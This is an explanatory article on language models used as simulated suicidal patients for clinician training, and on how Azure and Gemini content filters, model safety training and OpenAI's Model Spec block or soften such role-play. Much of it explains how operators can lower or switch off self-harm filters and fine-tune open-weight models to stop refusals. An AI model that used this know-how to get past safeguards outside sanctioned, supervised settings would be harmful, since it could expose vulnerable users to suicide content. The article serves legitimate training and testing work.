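# Language models as simulated patients who speak about suicide, self-harm and drug use, and the safety filters that limit them

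## What is a simulated patient, and why does it need to talk about suicide?

A simulated patient is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to answer as a patient would. Its author supplies a persona, a written description of the patient's history, symptoms and manner of speaking. A user then interviews the model much as they would interview someone in a clinic. Older medical writing also uses "simulated patient" for human actors, but an actor who plays the same patient for every trainee is usually called a standardised patient.

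Teachers use simulated patients to help nurses, psychologists, doctors and crisis-line volunteers practise difficult conversations. Researchers and developers also use them as test personas, having them talk to other chatbots to find out how those chatbots treat a person in distress.

In either role, the patient often has to talk about suicide, self-harm or drug use, because real patients do. The companies that make language models have worked to limit such talk, since careless output about suicide can harm a vulnerable person. A simulator for practising suicide interviews therefore needs output very close to what the model's makers have tried to prevent.

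### What a suicide risk assessment asks

A suicide risk assessment is an interview in which a clinician tries to judge how likely a patient is to attempt suicide. It mainly covers suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life. These range from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan and the intent to carry it out. Self-harm, which is deliberate injury to oneself with or without a wish to die, can occur without suicidal ideation, and vice versa.

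Much of the interview follows the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *Using GenAI to Train Mental Health Professionals in Suicide Risk Assessment* (Elyoseph, Levkovitch and colleagues) describes it as the main instrument in current practice. The scale grades the severity of suicidal ideation in five steps, listed below in the order given in *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, a study from Nairobi. The right-hand column adds what each step requires of a simulated patient.

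| Step | What the clinician is asking about | What the patient must be able to convey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead | That not waking up would be a relief |
| 2 | Active thoughts of suicide, nothing specific | That killing themselves has crossed their mind |
| 3 | Thoughts that include a method | That they have considered how |
| 4 | Intent | That they might act on the thoughts |
| 5 | Intent with a plan | That they have worked out some of the details |

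*High depression symptomatology and mental pain characterize suicidal psychiatric patients* explains that the clinician starts with the first two questions and asks the other three if the patient says yes. If a simulated patient cannot say yes at the start, the clinician never reaches the rest of the scale. The third question is the most awkward for a simulation, because a truthful answer would normally name a method, at least in general terms.

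Besides severity, the scale covers the intensity of suicidal thoughts: how often they come, how long they last, whether the patient can control them, what stops the patient from acting on them, and the reasons for them. It also covers behaviour, including past attempts, attempts that the patient broke off or someone else interrupted, preparations, and self-injury without a wish to die. The full version that young people in Nairobi completed for *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality* also covered triggering events, past treatment and protective factors, which make an attempt less likely.

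Trainees easily miss that last group. Elyoseph and colleagues built a simulated patient called Sarah, a 17-year-old who had moved to a new country and felt she was a burden to her friends. In their sample interview, a participant found out that Sarah had suicidal thoughts almost every day, a plan and sometimes a strong urge to act. The automatic feedback gave the interview only 6 out of 10, in part because the participant had not explored Sarah's love of sport or anything else that might protect her.

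Patients sometimes answer a question about suicidal thoughts on a form before the interviewer raises the subject. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire that patients usually complete themselves. They give each problem a score between 0, if it has not troubled them in the past fortnight, and 3, if it has troubled them almost daily. The ninth item asks whether they have felt that they would be better off dead, or have thought about hurting themselves. Because it combines a passive wish to die with thoughts of self-harm, any score above zero is a reason to start asking about suicide but indicates little about how great the risk is. A simulated patient with a suicidal persona must also be able to score above zero on this item.

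### Why clinicians get so little practice

Around 817,000 people die by suicide each year, according to a figure cited by Elyoseph and colleagues, yet few clinicians rehearse the interview that might identify someone at risk. There are too few experts to teach it, and courses tend to stay theoretical. They write that professionals usually, at best, watch a video of an assessment and never conduct several of their own with different kinds of patient. Darnell, Pierson and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Innovative Technologies to Train Nurses in Suicide Safety Planning*, found the same gap in continuing education, where courses rarely let trainees practise and get feedback. The obstacle is labour, because an instructor can pair off a large class for role-play but cannot watch every pair and comment on what each trainee said.

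Clinicians' reluctance to treat suicidal patients makes the shortage worse. The 43 mental health professionals in Elyoseph and colleagues' study had almost 14 years' experience on average, and all had worked with suicidal patients. Before trying the simulator, they rated their willingness to take on patients at risk of suicide at 4.76 on a scale from 0 to 10. This was a small convenience sample from an online seminar, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but earlier studies the paper cites also found reluctance.

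Health students are reluctant to ask directly about suicide partly because they fear that the question will embarrass or upset the patient, according to Roux, Okuya and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Virtual Simulation to Train Nursing Students*. Some qualified nurses avoid the question because they would not know what to do with the answer. The research that Roux and colleagues review indicates that asking in a screening interview does not increase distress or suicidal thoughts. Teachers tell students this, but students often doubt it until they see a patient respond with relief. If a simulated patient refuses to answer the direct question or abruptly changes the subject, the trainee comes away with the belief that the exercise was meant to correct.

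### Actors, scripts and language models

Medical schools first used actors to give students practice. The neurologist Howard Barrows, at the University of Southern California, had noticed that hardly anyone watched students examine patients, so their errors persisted. In 1963 he coached a woman named Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic patient with multiple sclerosis. McWilliams learned the physical signs and the anxiety of the real patient on whom the case was based, and she filled in a checklist after each student examined her. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* describes a hostile reception, including complaints to the dean from medical schools across the country.

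The method nevertheless became common. *The Evolution From Standardized to Virtual Patients in Medical Education* (Hamilton, Molzahn and McLemore, 2024) cites a count in which all but eight of 195 American medical schools advertise standardised patients to applicants. Psychiatry uses them too. *Standardized patients in psychiatry* (Himmelbauer, Seitz and colleagues, 2018) describes compulsory training in Vienna in which one of four roles is a patient with depression or suicidal tendencies. For *Assessing the equivalency of face-to-face and online simulated patient interviews*, researchers hired actors from the University of Toronto's programme for 15-minute suicide risk interviews.

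Actors can say anything the role requires and show it in their face and voice. Their main limitation is the time they take. *Standardized Patient Practices* (Howley, Gliva-McConvey and Thornton, 2009) found that North American programmes paid only about $16 an hour for playing a case, but a school also has to find, coach and debrief the actors. *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training* (Bosse, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) compared two groups of about 35 medical students who practised talking to the parents of sick children. The course took 172 person-hours with actors and 112 when students played the parents for each other, and the role-playing students did slightly better in the final examination. Even so, Bosse and colleagues would keep actors for emotionally demanding scenes, which surely include suicide interviews. Actors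 also tire, and their performances vary. Hamilton and colleagues add that casting children raises ethical concerns, which matters here because many of the patients are young.

Scripted programs do not need an actor. Roux and colleagues' program shows an animated man with severe depression and an imminent risk of suicide. The student picks each question from a list, and the patient answers with the words, voice and facial expression that the designers chose for that branch. Asking outright about suicidal thoughts earns two points, asking vaguely about "dark thoughts" earns one, and reminding the patient that his children would be orphans loses two. *High School Educator Training by Simulation to Address Emotional and Behavioral Concerns* describes a similar program for teachers, made by the company Kognito, with menus of things to say to a troubled pupil.

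A script treats every learner alike, any number of learners can use it at any hour, and its writers control everything the patient says. In Roux and colleagues' program, a student who writes a poor care plan learns that the patient went on to attempt suicide on the ward. No filter interferes, because people wrote every line in advance. The weakness of a script is that students choose questions from a menu, so they only have to recognise the right one rather than find the words and say them, as they must in a clinic.

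Trainees can ask a patient played by a language model anything, in any wording. Such patients are also quick to set up. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, 26 of them from the last two years of its search. In 20 of the 23 studies that tested such patients, the developers left the model unchanged. Most shaped the patient with written instructions about the scenario, behaviour, emotions and style of speech. The patients had chest pain, rheumatic disease, strokes and many other conditions, and two studies simulated abused children, but the review lists no patient whose problem was suicidal thoughts. *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention* (Holmes, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies up to early 2024. Of these, 33 used language models to identify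 people at risk, and their use in training people was only beginning to appear.

### The crisis-line simulator

The Trevor Project, which runs crisis lines for young LGBTQ people in the United States, had started much earlier. Until 2021 its staff led every practice role-play in person. Its former executive Sam Dorison told Hepburn, in *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?*, that this was a bottleneck. He dates the first work on an artificial caller to 2018 or early 2019. Google's charitable arm gave $2.7 million and lent nearly 30 employees to a wider collaboration that included this work. In March 2021 The Trevor Project announced the Crisis Contact Simulator, and noted that almost 70% of its digital counsellors volunteered on nights and weekends, when trainers were not at work.

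The engineers chose GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, and trained it further on transcripts of role-plays between staff and trainees, according to the newsletter article *Chatbots Against Depression*. Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* says there were thousands of transcripts. Staff then talked to the simulator and judged whether its replies were sensible, specific and authentic. The first persona, "Riley", was an anxious and depressed teenager in North Carolina. The second, "Drew", was a 21-year-old in California whose co-workers harassed him. Trainees did their first two role-plays with the simulator and the later ones with staff. By December 2021, The Trevor Project had trained more than 1,000 counsellors this way (The Trevor Project, 2021).

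Drew told trainees about his suicidal thoughts only if they asked, Dan Fichter, the project's head of engineering, told Metz in *How chatbots are being used to train crisis counselors*. Trainees had to type the question themselves, which they would not do if they chose it from a menu. Fichter said that for most of them, it was probably the first time they had ever typed "Are you thinking of killing yourself?"

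The simulator used GPT-2, which continued text in the style of its training examples and which nobody had trained to refuse. This gave it an advantage over simulated patients built on current commercial models, whose makers have trained them to respond to talk of suicide by offering help.

### When the patient cannot answer

Suppose a teacher writes a persona called Martin, a 46-year-old whose marriage has ended and who sleeps badly. He has thought about suicide most nights for three weeks. He has considered a method but has no plan. He made an attempt in his twenties, and the thought of his daughter holds him back. A trainee hears about the divorce and the bad nights and then asks, "Have you had thoughts of killing yourself?"

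If the simulation works, Martin says something like, "Most nights, yes. I haven't told anyone that." The trainee then has to stay calm and complete the assessment by finding out whether Martin has thought about how he would do it, whether he means to act, whether he has tried before, and what has stopped him. The persona includes all of these answers, and a good interviewer can draw them out.

Now suppose the model breaks character, meaning that it stops playing the patient. It writes that it is sorry to hear about these feelings and gives the trainee the number of a crisis line, although the trainee is not suicidal and was supposed to be the one offering help. The interview ends at the second step of the Columbia scale, after the trainee has practised only one question.

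A milder failure is harder to notice. Martin stays in role but answers, "I've been low, but I'd never do anything like that." The trainee records a low risk, which is wrong according to the persona. Nothing on the screen shows the mistake, and feedback based only on the conversation may well be positive.

Real patients also deny or play down their suicidal thoughts, and trainees must practise with people who do. Dorison told Hepburn that his later company, ReflexAI, makes some of its personas less willing to share than others, because callers differ in the same way. For a denial to be useful practice, the trainee must be able to find out what it hides. The teacher might specify that Martin says no the first time, mentions having given away his dog, and admits the truth if the trainee picks up on the dog and asks again without judgement. The trainee can then learn to notice the hint and return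 to the question. When the model's safeguards produce the denial, there is no hint, and asking again does not bring out an admission. The trainee cannot tell from a single reply whether the denial comes from the teacher's instructions or the safeguards.

### Safety filters and safety training

Two kinds of safeguard can cause these failures. One is a safety filter, a classifier separate from the main model that scores the model's input or output for categories such as self-harm. It blocks the text when the score reaches a set threshold.

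Safety training changes how the model itself answers, for example by teaching it to refuse, soften what it writes or add a crisis line number. These changes appear in the patient's own words, so a trainee may see a gentler or healthier Martin and have no sign that safety training is the cause.

Safety filters and the model's training can both affect the same conversation. The operator, the organisation that builds a product on the model and sets its instructions and filters, generally has more control over the filters than over the training.

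## Where is suicidal speech blocked, and which of the blocks can be adjusted?

Suppose a trainee interviewing Martin types, "Have you thought about ending your life?" The training program sends this question, along with Martin's persona and the conversation so far, to the company that hosts the model. A safety filter may check the question before the model receives it. The model then writes a reply, shaped by its safety training, and a second filter may check that reply before the trainee sees it. The hosting company may later review the messages for breaches of its rules.

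Operators can change many of the filter settings themselves, within limits that differ between companies, but no setting switches off the model's training. Operators easily confuse filtering with training, because a simulated patient who will not talk about suicide looks much the same whichever is responsible.

### The filter on the question

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and many others on its cloud service, Azure. An operator can set one filter for the input, which Microsoft applies before the request reaches the model, and another for the output. If the input filter blocks the trainee's question, the model never runs, and the training program gets an error code instead of Martin's answer.

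The program's designers then decide what the trainee sees. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers who use the company's Gemini models, recommends a friendly message that the app could not fulfil the request under its content guidelines. That would suit a shopping assistant, but a nursing student who has finally asked about suicide directly would learn that the question broke a rule. The sample error in Google's *Safety settings* would be worse, since it includes an instruction to modify the input and try again. A trainee who did so would probably ask something vaguer, such as whether Martin has had dark thoughts, which is the habit that suicide training is meant to break.

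The question itself should normally pass. In a chat, Microsoft checks the user's latest message for self-harm, and the question neither expresses a wish to die nor asks for a method. Trainees are more likely to be blocked when they summarise what the patient has said, as good interviewers do, because a message such as "So you've wished you were dead, and you've thought about how you'd do it" restates the patient's suicidal thoughts. A test persona is even more likely to be blocked, because everything it says reaches the chatbot under test as a user's message.

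Azure also checks the input for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Microsoft counts a user's attempt to replace the persona the operator gave the model as a jailbreak, and mentions elaborate role-play as one form jailbreaks can take. A persona normally goes in the operator's instructions. A teacher who types one into an ordinary chat window instead could set off this check before anyone mentions suicide.

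### The model's own training

Once the question has passed, the answer depends on how the model's makers trained it to respond to talk of suicide. OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) describes how its models are intended to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules come first, and nothing anyone writes in a conversation can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, then the developer's (here called the operator), then the user's. Guidelines come last, and the model may set them aside when the context suggests it.

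One root-level rule forbids the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and requires it to advise anyone in imminent danger to get help immediately. The rule covers hints as well as plain statements. Separate guidance on supporting people who talk about their mental health has only user-level authority, so an operator can replace it with explicit instructions. By default, the model acknowledges the person's feelings, avoids judgement and offers crisis resources where appropriate.

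Neither passage forbids the model to play someone who is suicidal. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, the rule is that the model should go along with role-play, and an invented statement is not a lie when the user has no reason to expect the truth. When Martin says, "Most nights, yes," he is not encouraging anyone to do anything. OpenAI's rules therefore seem to allow most of a suicide risk assessment.

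The question about method comes closer to what OpenAI prohibits. Martin can presumably say that he has considered a method, and perhaps what kind. But OpenAI gives self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model could do by simply obeying a user or developer. Because the rule against enabling self-harm is a root-level rule, an operator cannot unlock detailed instructions by explaining that the patient is fictional or the purpose educational.

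A model can still break character where the rules would let it continue, perhaps because it returns to the helper's role it has learned. According to the Model Spec, OpenAI designs its models to play one participant in a conversation, the assistant. In one of the document's examples, a user writes, "I think I might actually kill myself," and the assistant replies with sympathy and crisis line numbers. In a simulation, the assistant has to say the suicidal line and the user has to respond supportively.

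The trainee then sees a crisis-line message or a softened answer. Softened answers may have become more common since GPT-5, when OpenAI began training its models to prefer "safe completions", which give as much of an answer as the rules allow, over flat refusals. The change benefits most users, but it could lead a simulated patient like Martin to admit to feeling low and leave out his suicidal thoughts.

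OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text, can teach unintended behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A suicide interview in which the assistant plays the patient is surely one of the less common situations, so an operator has to test how a particular model handles it rather than rely on the Spec.

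OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and a few other matters, but none to the self-harm rule. OpenAI also directs its models to take extra care with self-harm and suicide when users say they are under 18. This protection is meant for young users, not for simulated patients, but an operator who simulates adolescent patients should still check that the model distinguishes the persona's age from the user's.

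### The filter on the answer

The output filter can stop a reply even if it is exactly what Martin's author wanted. Microsoft's Azure then normally returns no text, only a code showing that the content filter ended the reply. If a program displays the reply while the model is still writing it, words appear until the filter detects a problem, so the trainee may read half of Martin's disclosure and then nothing more.

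Google also deletes the blocked text. *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide for cloud customers, says that the filter gives the model no feedback, so the model isn't told that its answer was blocked. Depending on how the program stores the conversation, the patient's most important answer may be missing from it when the next question is asked.

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request finish unfiltered and attaches an error message to the result. A teacher who tests a scenario only once, at such a time, could conclude that it works and then find it blocked in class.

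Output filters matter more than input filters for most training simulators, because the patient makes nearly all the suicidal statements. Azure has separate settings for the two, so an operator could relax the filter on Martin's answers without changing the one on the trainee's messages.

### Monitoring after the interview

The provider may check the conversation again after it has ended. In addition to filtering, Microsoft monitors Azure's OpenAI service for content and behaviour that suggest a customer is breaking the product terms. OpenAI has usage policies as well as the Model Spec, and warns, for example, that some forms of deliberate deception with its models break those policies and may lead to action against a developer's account.

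Trainees see nothing when monitoring flags their conversations. But if the provider decides that the operator has broken its terms, the operator could lose access, and every simulated patient in the program would stop working. Fifty students interviewing Martin in one afternoon would produce an unusual amount of text about suicide from a single account. Microsoft and OpenAI do not list suicide training as a breach in these documents, but an automatic check might well flag it.

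### How a filter scores text

A filter scores text separately in a few categories, such as hate speech or self-harm. The score may measure how likely the text is to be harmful (probability) or how bad the harm would be (severity). Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, one about a robot that punched someone and one about a robot that slashed someone up. The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe.

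Developers can reach Gemini through the Gemini API or Google Cloud, which score text differently. The Gemini API grades probability as negligible, low, medium or high, and does not use severity. Google Cloud gives each text two scores between 0 and 1, one for probability and one for severity, and sorts each score into the same four grades. Its standard method blocks the text if either grade reaches the threshold.

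In a sample result that Google publishes, a reply scored 0.95 (high) for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 (medium) for severity. Even a filter set to block only high scores would have blocked this reply because of its probability. A simulated patient's calm statement about suicide could be blocked for the same reason, even if its severity score is low.

Microsoft's Azure filter grades text only by severity, as safe, low, medium or high in each category, and never blocks text rated safe. Its default threshold for self-harm is medium, so it blocks text rated medium or high in both questions and answers.

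### Why describing suicidal thoughts can look like encouraging them

Under Microsoft's definitions, a patient who admits to wanting to die can receive the same grade as a bully who urges someone else to die. The medium level of the self-harm category includes "fantasies, desire, wishes or personal experiences" about self-harm or suicide. It also includes bullying that incites people to harm themselves, and the sample text for that level is an insult telling the reader to commit suicide.

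The table below shortens the definitions for each level. The examples from Martin are guesses based on those definitions, not results from running the filter.

| Level | What Microsoft includes | What Martin might say | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Self-harm terms in medicine, education, news or statistics | "The leaflet had a page on self-harm." | Allows it |
| Low | Fictional characters planning suicide; personal experience of self-harm, including seeking help | "I saw a counsellor years ago, after I'd hurt myself." | Allows it |
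| Medium | Wishes, fantasies and personal experiences about suicide; incitement to self-harm | "Most nights I wish I were dead." | Blocks it |
| High | Methods and instructions; glorification of suicide | A detailed account of how he would do it | Blocks it |

Personal experience of self-harm appears at both the low and medium levels, and a fictional character who plans suicide counts as low. Martin is fictional, but nothing in his reply shows this. A real user of a counselling app could write the same sentence, so a classifier that scores only the sentence cannot distinguish the two.

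Small changes in wording could also decide whether a reply is blocked. A filter might block "I think about killing myself most nights" but pass "Most nights, yes", which does not mention suicide. A trainee who received the shorter answer from one simulated patient and an error from the next would struggle to see why, since both answers meant the same thing.

Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. A school whose students practise interviews in Arabic or Swahili would have to test the classifiers itself.

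Drug use fits the filter categories less neatly than suicide does. Azure's four harm categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and their definitions don't mention drugs, so a patient who describes injecting heroin might pass the filter unless the classifier treated the account as self-harm. In Gemini, Google puts illegal goods and services under dangerous content. OpenAI's training also limits talk of drugs, because a root-level rule in the Model Spec forbids its models to facilitate or encourage illicit behaviour. As with suicide, a patient can describe a drug habit without breaking that rule, but staying within it is harder when the trainee asks for practical details.

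### What operators can change on Gemini

Google lets developers adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They can also adjust a newer filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the other filters. The settings are "Off", "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most". "Block few" blocks only text with a high probability of harm, "Block some" also blocks text with a medium probability, and "Block most" also blocks text with a low probability.

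For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are "Off" by default. Google says the models are safe enough for most uses without them and advises developers to add filters only if an application consistently needs them. Its guide for cloud customers also gives "Off" as the default for recent models, but a code sample on the same page still labels blocking at medium as the default. Operators can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a setting explicitly.

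Google has no separate filter for self-harm, which it includes in dangerous content along with weapons and illegal goods. If an operator has switched this filter on and it blocks Martin, the operator cannot relax it for suicide alone. Google defines the category as text that promotes, encourages or gives instructions for harmful acts. A patient's account of his own thoughts should fall outside that definition, but the classifier makes an estimate and will sometimes be wrong.

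Operators can let everything through with either of two settings. "Off" returns the reply without scores, while "block none" includes the scores so that operators can apply their own rules. Google does not make "block none" available to all its cloud customers.

Other protections stay on for everybody. Google always blocks material that sexually exploits children and replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as account numbers. Google also mentions built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Self-harm does not appear among these fixed protections. Still, a persona who describes childhood sexual abuse, as some suicidal patients do, might trigger one of them, and the operator could not turn it off. Google's Prohibited Use Policy still applies when an operator loosens the filters.

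Google does not update the adjustable filters for Gemini versions it has already released, so an operator who has tested a simulated patient on one version can expect the filters to stay the same. Google may change them for later versions, so the operator needs to repeat the test when switching to a newer one.

### What operators can change on Azure

Azure's self-harm filter is on by default, and any customer can change its threshold. The strictest setting blocks text graded low, medium or high in severity, and the most permissive setting open to all customers blocks only high. At that setting, methods, instructions and praise of suicide remain blocked, but Martin's wish to be dead should get through if the classifier grades it as Microsoft's definitions suggest. Most suicide interviews need the patient to say little more than that. Answers to the third question on the Columbia scale may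 still be blocked, since even a brief mention of a method could be graded high.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to use OpenAI's models on Azure with the filter switched off or set to "annotate only", which labels text without blocking it. According to Microsoft's documentation from December 2025, only "managed customers" can apply, and it is not currently possible to become one. A hospital or university without that status therefore could not apply.

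An operator cannot delete the self-harm control without approval, but can override it by adding a control for the same risk at a different level, as Microsoft explains. The default set of filters cannot be edited, so the operator has to create a new set and assign it to the model. A single request can also name the set of filters it uses, so a training program could use a looser filter for Martin's replies and keep the default for everything else. The person who writes Martin's persona usually cannot do any of this, because the settings require administrator rights on the Azure account.

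A custom filter may not fully override the default one. In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, Rehman (2025) complained on Microsoft's support forum that the default filter kept blocking harmless phone numbers despite a custom filter. A Microsoft moderator replied that a custom filter usually helps, but that the default still applies to most customers and may keep blocking some content unless they obtain approval. The official instructions, however, describe the threshold as adjustable. Although the case concerned personal data rather than self-harm, it is a good reason to check that a new threshold has taken effect.

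### Why turning off a filter does not change the patient

Suppose that Martin, a simulated patient, answers a trainee's question about suicide by giving the number of a crisis line. On Gemini, the operator finds that every adjustable filter is already off. On Azure, the operator gets approval to remove the self-harm filter and removes it, but Martin still gives the same number.

A safety filter can block a reply but cannot write one, so when a simulated patient recommends a crisis line, that reply comes from the model and the filter has let it through. In its guide for cloud customers, Google describes filters as a barrier against harmful output and states that they "don't directly influence the model's behavior". If the filter is turned off, the trainee sees whatever the model writes, including refusals and softened answers that come from its training.

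An operator can usually tell whether a filter or the model itself blocked a reply, even though a trainee cannot. A filter leaves an error code or a note that filtering ended the reply, often with the category. A refusal from the model looks like an ordinary, complete message. If the logs show a normal ending and Martin is recommending a helpline, changing the filter's threshold won't help. If they show a self-harm block, rewriting the persona may not help, because the filter acts on the model's output.

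Sometimes the filter and the model are both involved. Elhanafy (2025) wanted an AI agent on Azure to recognise signs of self-harm and follow a set procedure. Elhanafy set the self-harm filter to its lowest level of blocking and gave the agent firm instructions, but the agent sometimes ignored the instruction to use its tools, and sometimes its run ended incomplete. One forum post is not enough to establish the cause. The filter could have caused the incomplete runs, since it still blocks high-severity text at that setting. But a filter does not make a model ignore its instructions, so that problem probably lay in the model.

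An operator can change the model's instructions but not its training. The persona can state that the conversation is a training exercise for clinicians, that the trainee is not the patient, and that Martin should answer direct questions about suicide truthfully. Under the Model Spec, such instructions can replace the default way of supporting a distressed user but not the root-level rule on self-harm. If the model follows the instructions imperfectly, the operator can try a different model or one whose training the operator can alter.

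### What differs with open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run these open-weight models. The trainee's conversation then doesn't pass through a hosting company, so there is no input filter, output filter or abuse monitoring unless the operator installs them.

Safety training is part of a model's weights, so an open-weight model may refuse to play Martin even on a university's own computer. But the operator can train it further, for example on role-plays in which patients answer questions about suicide openly. The Trevor Project did something similar with GPT-2, which had not been trained to refuse.

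Further training is harder to control than a filter threshold. An operator who trains a model to speak freely as a suicidal patient may also make it more likely to describe suicide methods, and no provider's filter will catch the result. The operator becomes responsible for the safeguards that a hosting company would otherwise supply. Licences may restrict how a model is used, and the law applies wherever it runs.

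Open-weight models can still be filtered, because many organisations use them through a cloud service and are subject to its rules. The default filter settings in Microsoft's setup template cover models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral as well as OpenAI. A school that chose one of the open-weight models to avoid filtering, but ran it on Azure, would start with the self-harm threshold at medium.

### Who controls each layer

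| Layer | Who controls it | How an operator can lawfully adjust it | What the adjustment leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the trainee's question | The host sets the limits; the operator chooses within them | Gemini: choose any threshold, with "Off" as the default. Azure: block only high, or get approval to switch it off | The model's training, fixed protections and usage policies; on Azure, also the filter on the answer |
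| The model's safety training | The company that made the model | Give clear instructions within the maker's rules, or choose another model | Rules that no instruction can override, and all the filters |
| Filter on the patient's answer | The host sets the limits; the operator chooses within them | As for the question; Azure lets the operator set it separately | What the model writes, including refusals and softened answers |
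| Fixed protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material | The host | No adjustment available | – |
| Abuse monitoring and usage policies | The host or the model's maker | Keep to the terms, and ask the provider if a use is in doubt | The filters and the model's training |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own computers | The operator, within the licence | Add filters, or train the model further | Adding filters leaves the safety training in place; neither step removes legal duties |

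## How often do filters and safety training spoil the simulation?

Safety filters rarely block simulated patients' answers on average, but they can remove most of a patient's answers to the one question a suicide risk assessment depends on. The effects of safety training are harder to count. The few direct tests suggest that several models will play a patient who admits to suicidal thoughts when told that the interview is a clinical exercise, although some models break character in other circumstances.

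### Blocked forms and missing answers

The most detailed counts come from *The Average Patient* (2026), in which researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University had 17 models play psychiatric patients. They mainly studied whether the patients resembled real people, but they also recorded how a self-harm filter affected the experiments. They ran many of the models through Microsoft's Azure and the Gemini models through Google.

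In the main experiments, the cloud platform's filter blocked 75 of 27,785 prompts, or 0.27%. Each prompt contained a one-line persona and a whole questionnaire. The filter blocked prompts before the model wrote anything, so each block meant one fewer completed questionnaire.

Of the 75 blocks, 68 were of PHQ-9 prompts that combined mild depression with a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The personas stated how severe the depression was, and half of them included this warning. For each of five OpenAI models, the filter blocked 13 or 14 of the 50 prompts with this combination, or 27% overall, a hundred times the average rate. The reason is unclear, since the prompts for severe depression contained the same question about suicidal thoughts and passed. The 50 prompts differed only in the order of the questions, so either the order or chance within the filter determined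 which ones were blocked.

On a questionnaire about eating disorders, the filter blocked 53 to 58 of the 450 prompts for each OpenAI model, or 12 to 13%. Here it mainly blocked prompts for the sicker patients, including about 20% of those for moderately severe and severe cases. It put the blocked prompts in its self-harm category. It blocked none of the prompts that used longer personas from two published simulators.

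The researchers also interviewed seven of the models, asking nine fixed questions on the topics of the PHQ-9. One was whether the patient had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Llama-3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, played 80 patients whose personas stated only the severity of their depression. The filter removed its answer to the question about death and self-harm in 78.8% of the interviews.

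Many of the missing answers could have been denials. In a small follow-up test, the filter blocked all four denials that repeated the words of the question, such as a patient saying they had never thought of hurting themselves, but passed all four that did not name what the patient was denying. By Microsoft's definitions, the default threshold should let a denial through. The researchers could not tell from a block whether the patient was suicidal, so they left suicidal thoughts out of their results for Llama-3.3.

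The filter lets through a short denial such as "No, nothing like that" but blocks the fuller answers that good interviewers encourage. A trainee interviewing this simulated patient would see vague denials and blanks, and might well mistake the blanks for admissions.

The other six models lost no interview answers, although their simulated patients often said they had thoughts of being better off dead. Such an admission is surely more alarming than a blocked denial, so the difference probably lies in how the platforms filtered each model. An operator who keeps losing one model's answers to the suicide question may be able to fix this by changing the model or the host.

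### Why a low average can mislead

The 0.27% average includes many prompts that were unlikely to be blocked. Some went to models without a filter, and others contained an anxiety questionnaire with no question about suicide. An operator planning interviews about suicide needs the block rate for suicidal patients on the chosen model, and a general average is a poor estimate of that rate.

Llama-3.3's interviews show how far the overall rate of lost answers can differ from the rate on the suicide question. Besides the suicide answers it removed, the filter removed 12 answers on the other eight topics, so about 75 of the 720 answers were lost, or roughly 10%. A developer who saw only this figure would not know that almost four in five suicide assessments had failed.

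Blocks on severe cases also do more damage than the same number of blocks spread evenly across all cases. Suppose a nursing course uses ten simulated patients, two of them suicidal, and the filter blocks those two. The course loses only a fifth of its patients but all of its practice in suicide risk assessment. If a developer tests a counselling chatbot on the same ten patients, the results will cover only the eight who aren't suicidal, and the chatbot may look safer than it is.

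Lost answers can also distort research. *The Average Patient* excluded nine of Llama-3.3's interviews because answers on topics other than suicide were missing. Including those interviews, and letting the scoring model infer the missing answers, made Llama's patients appear 1.4 to 1.9 times as varied. The blocked questionnaires were less of a problem because the filter acted before the models answered, so the blocking could not depend on what they answered. The blocked groups still counted for less in the results.

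Interviews are also more likely to be interrupted than single questions, because the filter can block any turn. Suppose that 12 turns of an interview with Martin touch on suicide, and that each has a 5% chance of being blocked. The chance that all 12 get through is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%. The other 46% of interviews would be interrupted at least once, affecting about 23 students in a class of 50.

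| Assumed chance of a block on each turn | Interviews with at least one block in 12 turns |
|---|---|
| 0.27% | 3% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 12% | 78% |

The first and last rows use rates from the questionnaires, where one prompt covered a whole form, so they show only the rough size of the effect. The calculation also assumes that blocks are independent, but they probably cluster, because a phrase that triggers the filter once is likely to trigger it again. If they clustered completely, a 5% rate would spoil only 5% of interviews.

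By the same arithmetic, the chance of a block on each turn has to stay under about 0.4% to keep interruptions below 5% of interviews. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an operator would have to see around 700 suicide-related turns pass without a block, or roughly 60 interviews with Martin. A teacher who tries the scenario twice before class therefore learns very little about how often blocks will occur.

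### Ordinary counselling and clinical notes

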